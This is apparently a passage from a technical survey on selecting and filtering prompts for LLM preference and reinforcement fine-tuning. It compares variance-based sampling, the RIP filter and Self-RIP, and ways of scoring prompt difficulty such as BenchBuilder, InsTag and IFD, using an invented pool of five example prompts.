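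The predictions tend to underestimate success rates, because a prompt that looked evenly balanced last time has probably become easier since. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) found that both MoPPS and the Kalman method drifted towards prompts with true success rates of 75–80%. At 80%, the variance is 0.16, compared with 0.25 at 50%. In the same paper's experiments, a Kalman filter of this kind also predicted less accurately than a method like MoPPS. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* found the reverse, so it isn't clear which predictor is better.

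A policy's results change less on prompts it has mastered. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, found that 81.2% of the problems a model fully solved on its second pass through the data were still fully solved on the third. The model may never have mastered some of the others, since it can get every attempt right by luck.

### Cheaper estimates for checkable tasks

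Several methods published in 2026 try to find useful prompts without sampling many responses to each. They were developed for reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where generating responses takes up much of the compute. The baseline is usually either plain GRPO, which samples equally from every prompt, or dynamic sampling, which generates full groups of responses for extra prompts and discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

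Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, samples a few responses to each prompt before deciding which prompts to keep. In a typical setting, it draws three times as many prompts as it needs and samples 16 responses to each. It keeps the prompts with success rates between 12.5% and 75% and generates 48 more responses to each. The range extends further below 50% than above it because a hard prompt's success rate usually moves towards 50% as the policy improves, while an easy prompt's moves away. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy, and dynamic sampling needed up to 4.0 times as many. With 16 per prompt, GRPO needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many, because the pilot used half of each prompt's responses.

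Pilot-Commit also permanently removes any prompt whose pilot responses all pass. This cut the number of responses per step by 23% with almost no change in accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a pilot of eight responses slightly more efficient than one of 16, but more likely to remove prompts too early. This difference in early removals follows from the agreement formula. If a prompt has a 90% success rate, all eight responses pass 43% of the time, but all 16 pass only 19% of the time.

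VIGOR (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*) selects prompts over several rounds. It starts with two responses per prompt, then adds four for the half with the highest variance, eight for the top quarter and 16 for the top eighth. This averages eight per prompt, the same as in the paper's GRPO baseline. GRPO needed up to 2.3 times as many responses to reach the same accuracy on mathematics, and 1.49 times as many on coding. Two responses are a very crude test, because even a perfectly balanced prompt has a 50% chance of showing no variance, but VIGOR still did better than giving the extra responses to random prompts.

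In METIS, the policy predicts its own reward variance. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, show the model three recent prompts with their measured variances, then ask it to predict the variance of a new prompt as a number between 0 and 0.25. They train on the one-eighth of candidates with the highest predictions, and they reward the model for accurate predictions as well as for correct answers. METIS reached its best accuracy up to 2.1 times as fast as training on random prompts, but the speedup varied a lot between models. The 2.1 figure is for Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, while Qwen3-4B-Base was only 1.1 times as fast, with average accuracy rising from 27.6% to 28.8%. The predictions added about 3.9% to the time per step.

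The smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained nothing. The parser could not read 93.5% of its predictions, typically because the model had tried to solve the problem instead of predicting its variance. Most candidates then got the same default score, so the selection was nearly random. Even when the predictions are readable, the method checks them only for the prompts it selects, so a wrong prediction of low variance gets no direct correction.

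ThinkPrior gets its first estimates from a smaller model. Sha and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model answer 250 problems 16 times each, then used its success rates to choose prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model. Combined with dynamic sampling, this reduced the number of responses the larger model generated by 10.6% with no change in average accuracy. Each run saved about 875 responses, but the first estimates required 4,000 from the smaller model. If every response took the same compute, the developer would need five runs to save more than the estimates used. The smaller model's responses take less compute, so fewer runs might be enough.

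Other methods treat prompt choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) arranges prompts in a tree by how similarly the policy represents them internally. A result on one prompt changes the estimates for its branch, and the uncertainty about a prompt grows the longer it goes unsampled. The share of prompts with mixed results was about 40% higher than with random choice. A version without the tree did about as well on this measure, and the tree mainly led to more training on rarer kinds of problem. No method was best on every benchmark.

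Okonkwo and colleagues instead track arcsin √p, a quantity from Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions. The noise in an estimate of p depends on p, but on this scale it is roughly constant, which makes a Kalman filter easier to apply. They also correct for the policy's steady improvement. Their method generated 48–57% fewer responses than dynamic sampling and scored 1.1–1.2 points higher on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO used 20% fewer responses than their method but scored nearly three points lower.

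### What carries over to preference labels

With pass-or-fail grades, the success rate p determines the variance, so a method that predicts p also predicts the variance. Reward-model scores with the same mean can have different variances. A prompt with a mean reward of 2 might have five identical responses or, like prompt B, responses with rewards from 1 to 3. Methods that track success rates, such as ThinkPrior and the Fisher–Rao method, would therefore need to track a different quantity. VIGOR and METIS use variance directly, and Zheng and colleagues have tested METIS on code graded by the share of tests passed. McKenzie and colleagues say their method could extend to RLHF, but they tested it only on mathematics.

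A more serious difference is that a reward model's scores are predictions. A program that checks a numerical answer is nearly always right, so more samples bring the estimated variance closer to the true variance. If a reward model is faulty, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Kim and colleagues say the most immediate open problem is extending their method to noisy rewards, including learned reward models.

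At the invented prices used earlier for a pool of 10,000 prompts, sampling costs $100 and human labels cost $1,000. A perfect predictor that needed no samples would save at most the $100, so a developer who pays people to label can afford more samples.

Five samples give only a rough estimate of variance when rewards are continuous. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimate is 71% of the true variance. That is precise enough to distinguish prompt B from prompt A, whose variance is about 90 times smaller, but not from a prompt with half of B's variance. Reducing the error to 20% takes 51 samples per prompt, which would cost $1,020 for the whole pool, slightly more than the labels.

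The idea behind Pilot-Commit transfers well to this setting. The developer can sample five responses to every prompt, then 46 more for the 2,000 prompts that look best. The second round costs $184 and removes many of the prompts that ranked high by luck. Staleness is also easier to manage, because a label is still a valid comparison of two responses after the policy changes. A developer who buys labels in a few large batches can sample again before each batch.

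A small labelling test can reveal differences that the reward model misses, which more sampling cannot do. The developer picks 100 pairs that the reward model scores almost equally and has two people judge each pair independently, for $200. If the responses are equally good, the two people should agree about half the time. If they agree on 75 of the 100 pairs, they are seeing differences that the reward model's scores don't capture, and ranking by spread is discarding prompts worth labelling.

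## When high spread means a faulty prompt

Prompt C, "Fix it please" with nothing attached, ranks highest on every measure of reward spread. Sampling more responses would not lower its rank, because some guesses at what "it" means really are worse than others. A developer who buys labels for high-spread prompts may therefore pay to label many prompts like C. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat high spread as a warning sign in *R.I.P*. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), removes prompts whose responses are poor or vary widely in quality.

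### Two hypotheses and three filters

The method relies on two hypotheses: that low-quality prompts, such as unclear or contradictory ones, tend to produce low-quality responses, and that they produce more varied responses, because the model has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out.

In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had a language model rate 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts on seven qualities, including clarity and completeness, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. For the best-rated prompts, the highest reward averaged 0.150 and the lowest 0.092. For the worst-rated prompts, the averages were 0.128 and 0.063. Poor prompts clearly led to worse responses, which is good support for the first hypothesis. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards grew only from 0.058 to 0.065, which gives the second hypothesis a little support.

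RIP takes the highest-scoring response as chosen (y⁺) and the lowest-scoring as rejected (y⁻). It keeps a prompt x only if all three of these conditions hold:

- r(x, y⁻) ≥ τ₁, so the rejected response has a high enough reward
- length(y⁻) ≥ τ₂, so the rejected response is long enough
- r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ≤ τ₃, so the reward gap is small enough

Length is there because earlier studies had linked longer responses, including rejected ones, to better trained models.

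To set the thresholds, Yu and colleagues tried cut-offs such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each quantity, trained models on the remaining prompts, and compared them on validation prompts. The best model used the median for all three quantities: a rejected reward of at least 0.126, a rejected length of at least 1,878 (apparently in characters) and a gap of at most 0.042. 23% of prompts passed all three filters, compared with the 12.5% expected if the filters were independent, so the filters remove some of the same prompts.

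Using medians on the five invented prompts gives a minimum rejected reward of 1 and a maximum gap of 0.2:

| | Prompt | Lowest reward | Reward gap | The two reward filters | Rank by PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you an AI?" | 3.0 | 0.2 | Keep | 3 |
| B | Mortgage explanation | 1 | 2 | Drop, gap too large | 2 |
| C | "Fix it please", nothing attached | −3 | 6 | Drop, fails both | 1 |
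| D | Olympiad proof | −3 | 0.1 | Drop, reward too low | 4= |
| E | Friend's overdose | 2.5 | 0.1 | Keep | 4= |

RIP nearly reverses PVar's ranking. It drops C, but it also drops B, an ordinary, faultless request. A and E pass the reward filters, though the length filter would probably remove A because "yes" is a short answer. E passes only because none of its five samples is the dangerous answer. With 64 samples, there is a 47% chance of at least one dangerous answer, and RIP would drop E too if the reward model scored that answer low.

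The first filter compares reward levels between prompts, but Bradley–Terry training does not determine those levels. Yu and colleagues mostly use ArmoRM, a reward model that was also trained on absolute ratings of single responses, so its reward levels should be more comparable between prompts. The filter might work less well with a reward model trained only on comparisons.

### Results on WildChat and HelpSteer2

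For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues took 20,000 English opening prompts from WildChat, after removing about 70,000 that asked the chatbot to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of the 20,000 prompts 64 times, scored the answers with ArmoRM, and used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst answers.

They compared RIP with several existing filters. Some judge the prompt's text, either by having a large language model rate its usefulness or by using InsTag, a program that tags a prompt's topics and intentions. Others measure the chosen response's perplexity (how unlikely the text is according to the model) or its instruction-following difficulty (roughly, how little the prompt helps the model predict the response). The last filter keeps pairs whose two responses share many words. WildBench, the third benchmark here, has 1,024 hard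 user requests, and a language model grades the answers with checklists. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Model judges prompt, useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Model judges prompt, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag, number of tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
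| InsTag, diversity of tags | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Perplexity | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Word overlap | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP's gain of 9.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 is far larger than the gains of a point or two from selecting by PVar. But RIP is clearly ahead of the other filters only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it beats word overlap by 0.5 points, well within the benchmark's margin of error of about two points, and on WildBench it beats the 0-to-5 judge by 0.4.

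When Yu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts that passed the filters, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 58.5, compared with 48.4 for 20,000 unfiltered prompts, so the gain doesn't come from training on fewer prompts.

Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct scored 67.5 on Arena-Hard before training, 70.5 after training on all 40,000 unfiltered prompts, and 82.9 after training on only the prompts that passed RIP's filter. Filtering therefore accounts for 12.4 of the 15.4 points gained, although the paper's abstract attributes the whole gain to RIP. Yu and colleagues reused the 8B model's thresholds, and 44% of the prompts passed, compared with 23% for the 8B model.

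RIP helped less with a different judge. When Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 10, with scores averaged over ten attempts, RIP raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.1 to 44.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 41.1 to 42.5.

HelpSteer2, a very different dataset, has about 10,000 prompts, each with two human-rated responses from other models. Filtering it with RIP raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 26.8 to 35.0. But the best configuration used only one of RIP's three filters, which kept prompts whose rejected response had a length of at least 1,303. This result is good evidence for a length filter, but no evidence that the full method works on human ratings.

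### What each filter contributes

On WildChat too, the gap filter added little to the scores. The two filters on the rejected response alone left 6,762 prompts, and the model trained on them scored 57.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 42.3 on Arena-Hard and 45.5 on WildBench. Adding the gap filter removed another third of the prompts and raised those scores by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1.

The gap filter helps on its own. Yu and colleagues trained on subsets of WildChat and had ArmoRM score the models' answers to validation prompts. The average score was 0.1831 with all the prompts, 0.1854 with the half that had the smallest gaps, and 0.1799 with the half that had the largest. It was 0.1857 with the half that had the highest rejected rewards, 0.1880 with the top 40% by rejected reward, and 0.1898 with the full method. Filtering by rejected reward alone therefore gives most of the benefit, and a small gap seems to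 help partly because it tends to go with a good rejected response.

The gap filter also probably doesn't work by removing unclear prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged 31.6% of the WildChat prompts to be low quality. Filtering by rejected reward cut this share to 7.9%, and filtering by rejected length cut it to 14.5%, but filtering by gap cut it only to 26.5%. Applying all three filters together removed every such prompt.

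The prompts that RIP removed show the same mixture. One group of 804 resembled prompt C, consisting of film-script dialogue with no request attached. Another 646 asked for a very short reply to a chat message. These prompts were clear and their rejected responses scored above average, but the length filter removed most of them because the responses were short, as the user had asked. The gap filter removed bare snippets of code and short technical questions, such as how to fix an "access denied" error when uploading files. Yu and colleagues accept that large-gap prompts are not necessarily low quality, but suggest that a lack of detail makes them less useful for training.

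### Self-RIP

The surviving prompts can also be used as examples for generating new ones. In Self-RIP, Yu and colleagues give Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct eight randomly chosen survivors and have it write another prompt in the same style. They discard near-duplicates and prompts that mention images, collect 20,000, and filter those by the reward and length of the rejected response. They compare Self-RIP with Self-Instruct, an older method that here draws its eight examples from unfiltered WildChat.

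| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Self-Instruct, then filtered | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Self-RIP before the final filter | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Self-RIP | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Good examples do lead to better prompts. At the same two thresholds, 34% of the WildChat prompts passed, compared with 81% of the Self-Instruct prompts and 94% of the Self-RIP prompts. The final filter is harder to justify, because it improved Self-RIP's results on AlpacaEval 2 but worsened them on the other two benchmarks. Yu and colleagues nevertheless say that filtering both the examples and the new prompts gives the best results.

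Self-RIP doesn't need many examples. With 256 survivors to draw on instead of 4,538, it still scored 58.9 on AlpacaEval 2.

### Three rules that disagree

PVar ranks prompt C first, and RIP drops it. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a third method, eva, which treats the reward gap as an estimate of how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. Eva samples prompts for rewriting in proportion to their gaps, so a single draw from the five-prompt pool would have a 71% chance of picking C.

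Other work is also divided. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, drops a pair if the rejected response also scores well, which is nearly the reverse of RIP's first filter. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results in *AIR* that support RIP. They scored five responses to each prompt from 0 to 9, and prompts whose scores had a variance of at most 1.5 produced better models than prompts with higher variance.

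Huang and colleagues reconciled large gaps in a reward model's scores with small gaps in the policy's implicit rewards. That doesn't help here, because PVar, eva and RIP all measure spread with an outside reward model.

One possible explanation is that the prompt pools differ. WildChat contains fragments and nonsense, so high spread there may often mean a broken prompt, while in a curated pool it may mean a hard but answerable one. When Lee, Lee and Chang tried RIP on UltraFeedback, which is curated, it scored 8.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.9 with no filtering. This fits the explanation, but they used a weaker model and sampled only two responses per prompt. The baseline was also unstable, since training on unrefined prompts scored 17.6 in a later experiment with a similar setup.

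The choice of prompt pool may explain some of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it. Guo and colleagues got larger gains from high PVar on real Chatbot Arena conversations than on UltraFeedback, and He and colleagues found that low variance was better on UltraFeedback too.

Guo and colleagues also used fewer samples, five per prompt compared with 64 in RIP's main experiment. If rewards follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst is 2.3 standard deviations with five samples and 4.7 with 64. That doubles every prompt's gap without changing the ranking. The ranking changes when some prompts occasionally produce a terrible response. If 2% of a prompt's responses are terrible, the chance of getting at least one is 10% with five samples and 73% with 64. A large gap among 64 samples can therefore reflect a rare failure on an otherwise easy prompt.

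PVar is less sensitive to a single outlier, so it would rank such a prompt low, as RIP does. If the other 63 responses score the same, PVar is below 0.008. RIP and PVar conflict on prompts like C, whose responses vary throughout.

Yu et al. also tested RIP with fewer samples, and it raised the validation score by 0.0039 with eight samples per prompt, compared with 0.0067 with 64. But they tested the full method, so the test doesn't show whether small gaps are still better with eight samples. On HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt, the small-gap half beat the large-gap half, 0.1480 to 0.1448. He et al. found the same pattern with five responses per prompt. In both cases several models wrote the responses, so the spread partly measured differences between models. Neither result shows what happens when one policy answers the same prompt five times.

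The choice of rejected response could also matter. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200, training on the best and worst responses stopped helping or made the model worse. With 200 samples, rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the worst one, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score by about three points. RIP might therefore help by removing prompts whose worst response is too bad to be a useful comparison.

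Yu and colleagues tested this by rejecting the response at the 25th percentile of the scores, without filtering any prompts. Arena-Hard rose from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. These gains are more than half of RIP's on both benchmarks, though Yu and colleagues call them slight. AlpacaEval 2 didn't improve. After this change, filtering by gap kept about three-quarters of its effect on the validation score. So the choice of rejected response explains part of RIP's success. It can't explain the conflict by itself, because Guo and colleagues also reject the worst response in their main experiments.

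The reward models differ too. Guo and colleagues used a Skywork model, while RIP and eva used ArmoRM. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs with a wide gap under one strong reward model can look ambiguous under another. None of these papers compares high-spread and low-spread prompts under both Skywork and ArmoRM, so this explanation is untested.

Response quality seems to matter more than any of these differences in spread. He et al. held the distribution of score gaps fixed and varied how good the chosen response was. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 out of 9 did better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, by an average of 9.4 points across their benchmarks. PVar does not account for response quality, while RIP gets most of its benefit from it.

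The conflict between RIP and eva may be the easiest to resolve, because RIP deletes prompts and eva rewrites them. Lee, Lee and Chang rewrote prompts that RIP would tend to drop. If either of two sampled responses scored below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised the prompt and revised it, up to three times. A model trained on the resulting prompts scored 18.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.9 for the original prompts and 8.6 for RIP. The size of this gain is uncertain because the baseline is unstable, but rewriting also improved AlpacaEval 2 scores with a second base model and a second training method. A prompt that is poor training material as written can therefore still be worth revising.

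Each revision cost about $0.0026, far less than the hypothetical $1 for a human label. Revision works best when the missing detail is easy to supply. GPT-4o turned "Create a sentence using five synonyms" into a request for five synonyms of "happy", which keeps the task. Human judges checked 60 rewritten prompts and found that 8% had become a different task. For prompt C, GPT-4o would have to invent the attachment, and the policy could no longer learn from the new prompt to ask for a missing one.

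## Scoring the difficulty and complexity of a prompt

PVar and RIP score a prompt using the policy's responses. Other methods score how demanding the prompt is, often from its text alone, so that developers can collect labels for requests the model doesn't already handle well. But researchers use "difficult" for at least four different properties, and a prompt can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of difficulty

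A request is complex if it has many parts or needs specialised knowledge. This depends only on the text.

Policy difficulty is how badly the model in training does on the prompt, which can differ a lot from complexity. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, give examples of simple questions that are hard for models and advanced questions that are easy. One is a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of questions for language models, and two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong. A college-level question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest tenth, and both models got it right.

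Pair difficulty is how hard it is for a model to tell which of two responses is better. Qi and colleagues use "difficult" in this sense for pairs with a small implicit reward gap. Prompt A is the simplest in the invented pool, but its pairs are difficult because every response is a version of "yes".

Judging difficulty is how hard annotators find it to compare two responses. The gap between a reward model's scores may not reflect this difficulty. The model may score the longer of two essays on banning cars from a city centre much higher, while annotators split evenly. It may also give two translations of a shopping list the same score when any bilingual annotator can see that one leaves out the milk.

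| | Prompt | Complex request | Policy does badly | Reward model finds best and worst hard to tell apart | Annotators find the choice hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you an AI?" | No | No | Yes | Yes, the answers are nearly identical |
| B | Mortgage explanation | Slightly | Sometimes | No | No |
| C | "Fix it please", nothing attached | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, unless the guidelines cover missing attachments |
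| D | Olympiad proof | Yes | Always | Yes | Yes, without mathematical training |
| E | Friend's overdose | No | Rarely, but dangerously | Yes | Yes, without medical training |

Developers often remove prompts that annotators would struggle to judge. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) left out prompts containing code because their annotators weren't programmers. Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, including how to rate responses to unclear prompts, and removed unreliable annotators. Some of the judging difficulty therefore came from the guidelines and the annotators, not the prompts. Part of the rise, though, came from collecting up to five ratings per response and keeping only the three that agreed most.

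### Scores from the prompt alone

The simplest method is to have a language model score the prompt against a rubric. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), the complexity scale runs from 1–2 for trivial common-sense topics to 9–10 for tasks that need expert knowledge and several steps of reasoning, but the model grades the prompt and response together.

Wang and colleagues used a rubric to choose prompts for human labelling. A 43-billion-parameter model rated each prompt's complexity on a five-point scale, and they sampled the top level at twice the rate of each other level, which would make it a third of the sample. A reward model trained on the resulting labels scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. This was the highest score at the time. The score reflects all their choices, including careful annotation, so it doesn't show whether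 favouring complex prompts helped.

Rubrics also disagree about ambiguity. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025), GPT-4o rates difficulty from 1 to 10 based on complexity, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. Under that rubric, the missing attachment makes prompt C more difficult, so C could score higher than prompt B, which is clear. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) separates two other meanings of difficulty by asking Claude Opus 4.7 how hard a task is for a typical language model and, in a separate run, for a typical college graduate. The policy in training may be much stronger or weaker than a typical language model.

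BenchBuilder, the pipeline that Li, Chiang and colleagues used to make Arena-Hard, treats ambiguity as a fault. A language model checks whether a prompt meets seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The score is the number of criteria met, and the pipeline drops prompts that score below six. These examples show how it works:

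| Prompt | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| "Yo, what up my brother" | 0 |
| Who was US president in 1975? | 4 |
| Find an accelerating aeroplane's final speed and the force on it | 6 |
| Write a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video | 7 |

The president question meets four criteria, though almost any model can answer it. The aeroplane question scores high enough to keep, but answering it takes only two lines of school physics. The final speed is √(60² + 2 × 5 × 600), or about 98 metres per second, and the force is 50,000 × 5 = 250,000 newtons. A strong policy would get this right nearly every time, so the prompt has low policy difficulty despite its high score.

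Prompt D would probably meet every criterion except real-world application, and C would meet one or two at most, so BenchBuilder would keep D and drop C. But a more technical version of C could get through, such as "Fix the race condition in the attached scheduler without changing its interface." This describes a specific, realistic and technical task, and a model checking for required skills may not detect that nothing is attached. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, when given only the prompt, occasionally rated low-quality prompts as good or middling.

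Li, Chiang and colleagues estimate that scoring 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo or $45 with the open model Llama 3 70B. At those rates, scoring a pool of 10,000 prompts would cost $25 or $2.25. The real cost is probably several times higher, because they allow 250 tokens per prompt, but the scoring instructions alone are about 300 words and the model also has to write an explanation for each criterion. Even so, scoring is cheap compared with human labels.

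Two checks support the scores. On 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's decisions agreed 85.6% of the time with the majority vote of three other language models. A benchmark of 250 high-scoring WildChat prompts had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human preferences between models, compared with 0.46 for 250 random WildChat prompts. The second result is strong evidence that the criteria find good test questions, which separate strong models from weak ones. Neither check tested whether the prompts are good for training, which depends on whether they teach a particular policy something.

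*#InsTag* measures a prompt's complexity by counting its topics and intentions. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each query without a fixed list, which produced over 100,000 different tags. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, then merged spelling variants and tags with similar meanings, leaving about 6,600. They also merged tags that nearly always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". Tagging takes one model call per query, and they trained a smaller model to do it more cheaply.

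The tags are fairly accurate. GPT-4 judged all of a query's tags correct in 96.1% of cases, and a majority of three human annotators found no errors in a much smaller sample. But the number of tags is a crude measure of complexity. Prompt D might get only "mathematics" and "proof", while a request for a rhyming birthday invitation in French, under 50 words, could get five tags. Lu and colleagues also tag each query in a conversation separately, so a long chat about simple things can collect many tags. Prompt C would probably get one tag and rank near the bottom because it is short, not because it is unanswerable.

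Lu and colleagues tested tag counts with supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. They built ten training sets of 6,000 examples each, averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per example. Scores on MT-Bench, a small chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4, generally rose with the number of tags, though not reliably between sets with similar averages. All ten sets beat random selection, but they also covered every tag in the pool, while a random set covered about 72%, so some of their advantage may have come from variety.

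### Scores that also need responses

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much a prompt helps a model predict a given response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define it as

IFD(x, y) = L(y|x) / L(y)

Here L(y|x) is the model's average loss per token (the negative log-probability) on response y given prompt x, and L(y) is its loss on the response without the prompt. If the prompt reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, the IFD is 0.5. A score near 1 means the prompt barely reduced the loss, which they interpret as a sign that the instruction is hard for the model to follow. They discard examples that score above 1, since a prompt that makes its own response harder to predict probably doesn't match it. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects data for training models to design computer chips, also uses 1 as a natural cut-off that needs no tuning.

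That cut-off wouldn't reliably remove prompt C. If the response is a guess, such as a corrected Python function, "Fix it please" gives almost no information about it. The IFD might then be 0.97, making C one of the most "difficult" prompts in the pool. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* acknowledges that a high IFD can mean the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful.

Prompt D has the opposite problem. It could get a low IFD even though the policy fails to find a proof every time. Given a correct proof, the model predicts each token after seeing all the correct tokens before it, which is far easier than finding the proof. The problem statement introduces the symbols and the goal, so it could make the proof much easier to predict, which would lower D's IFD.

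The later paper *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divides perplexities, which are exponentials of the losses, instead of the losses themselves. This gives exp( L(y|x) − L(y) ). The cut-off is still 1, but the ranking can change. Suppose one prompt reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.0 and another reduces it from 0.8 to 0.3. Dividing losses gives 0.50 and 0.38, so the first prompt looks harder. Dividing perplexities gives 0.37 and 0.61, so the second looks harder.

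IFD takes little compute because the model only has to process the response twice, without generating anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained the scoring model briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that the scores would reflect what was difficult for that particular model. They also cite a follow-up study in which weak and strong models gave consistent scores. This means a tiny model can do the scoring, which reduces the compute further, but it also suggests that IFD mostly measures a property of the text rather than of a specific policy.

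The tests of IFD, like those of InsTag, used supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on the 5% of the Alpaca dataset with the highest IFD scores below the cut-off beat one trained on the full dataset. Human judges preferred its answers on 49 of 100 instructions and the other model's on 26. Models trained on random samples of up to 15% did worse than the one trained on the full dataset, and models trained on low-IFD examples did worst. However, the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was lower with the selected data (36.5) than with the full dataset (41.7).

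A further obstacle in preference labelling is that the developer doesn't yet have a reference response. Yu and colleagues used IFD as a filter for DPO by scoring the chosen response, which the developer knows only after a person or a reward model has compared the responses.

A more direct way to estimate policy difficulty is to compare the policy with a stronger model. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, have their fine-tuned model and GPT-4 each answer a prompt once, and an existing reward model scores both answers. They keep the prompt if

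r(x, y_GPT-4) − r(x, y_policy) > ε

where ε is a threshold. The formula uses only a difference within one prompt, so it doesn't depend on reward levels that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. It costs one response from each model, plus the scoring.

A small difference can mean that both models succeeded or that both failed. Hu and colleagues assume that both succeeded. If GPT-4 also fails prompt D and scores −3, the difference is about zero, and the rule drops D as a prompt the policy can already handle. If the reference model could write the proof and scored 3, the difference would be 6, and the rule would keep D.

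For prompt C, the result depends on which responses are sampled. Suppose GPT-4's response is a request for the attachment, which scores 3, and the threshold is 1. The policy's five sampled rewards were −3, −1, 0, 2 and 3, so the rule would keep C if the policy's answer were one of the first three and drop it otherwise. Taking several samples from each model would make the comparison more reliable but use more compute.

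Hu and colleagues removed only about 10% of prompts by comparing the policy with GPT-4. A later step removed nearly 60% of the remaining response pairs, mainly because GPT-4 had given both responses the same score or extremely different ones, so most of their filtering was by pair difficulty. Their experiments compare reward models trained on the pairs before and after human review. Accuracy was about one point higher after review, but all the prompts had already passed the first filter, so the experiments don't show whether that filter helped.

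### How well the scores agree

Language models tend to agree with one another about difficulty, even when they are wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that different models gave similar estimates of how hard exam questions were for students, but these estimates differed from the students' actual results. The estimates fell in a narrow range and were usually too low, and larger models weren't reliably better. BenchBuilder's 85.6% agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that its scores are accurate.

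Human ratings aren't very reliable either. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025), professors' estimates correlated only moderately with one another, while two Gemini models showed moderate to high agreement.

Even accurate human ratings might not identify what models find difficult. Kordi and colleagues used the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six main datasets to estimate the difficulty of every question. Their formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of two rewards:

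P(model j answers question i correctly) = σ( ability_j − difficulty_i )

The estimates also predicted the results of newer models that weren't in the original data. Those models got steadily less accurate as the estimated difficulty rose. But most of the estimates' correlations with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and expert ratings, were below 0.3. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. The second figure may be low partly because that dataset included only problems from the hardest official level, which leaves less variation to explain.

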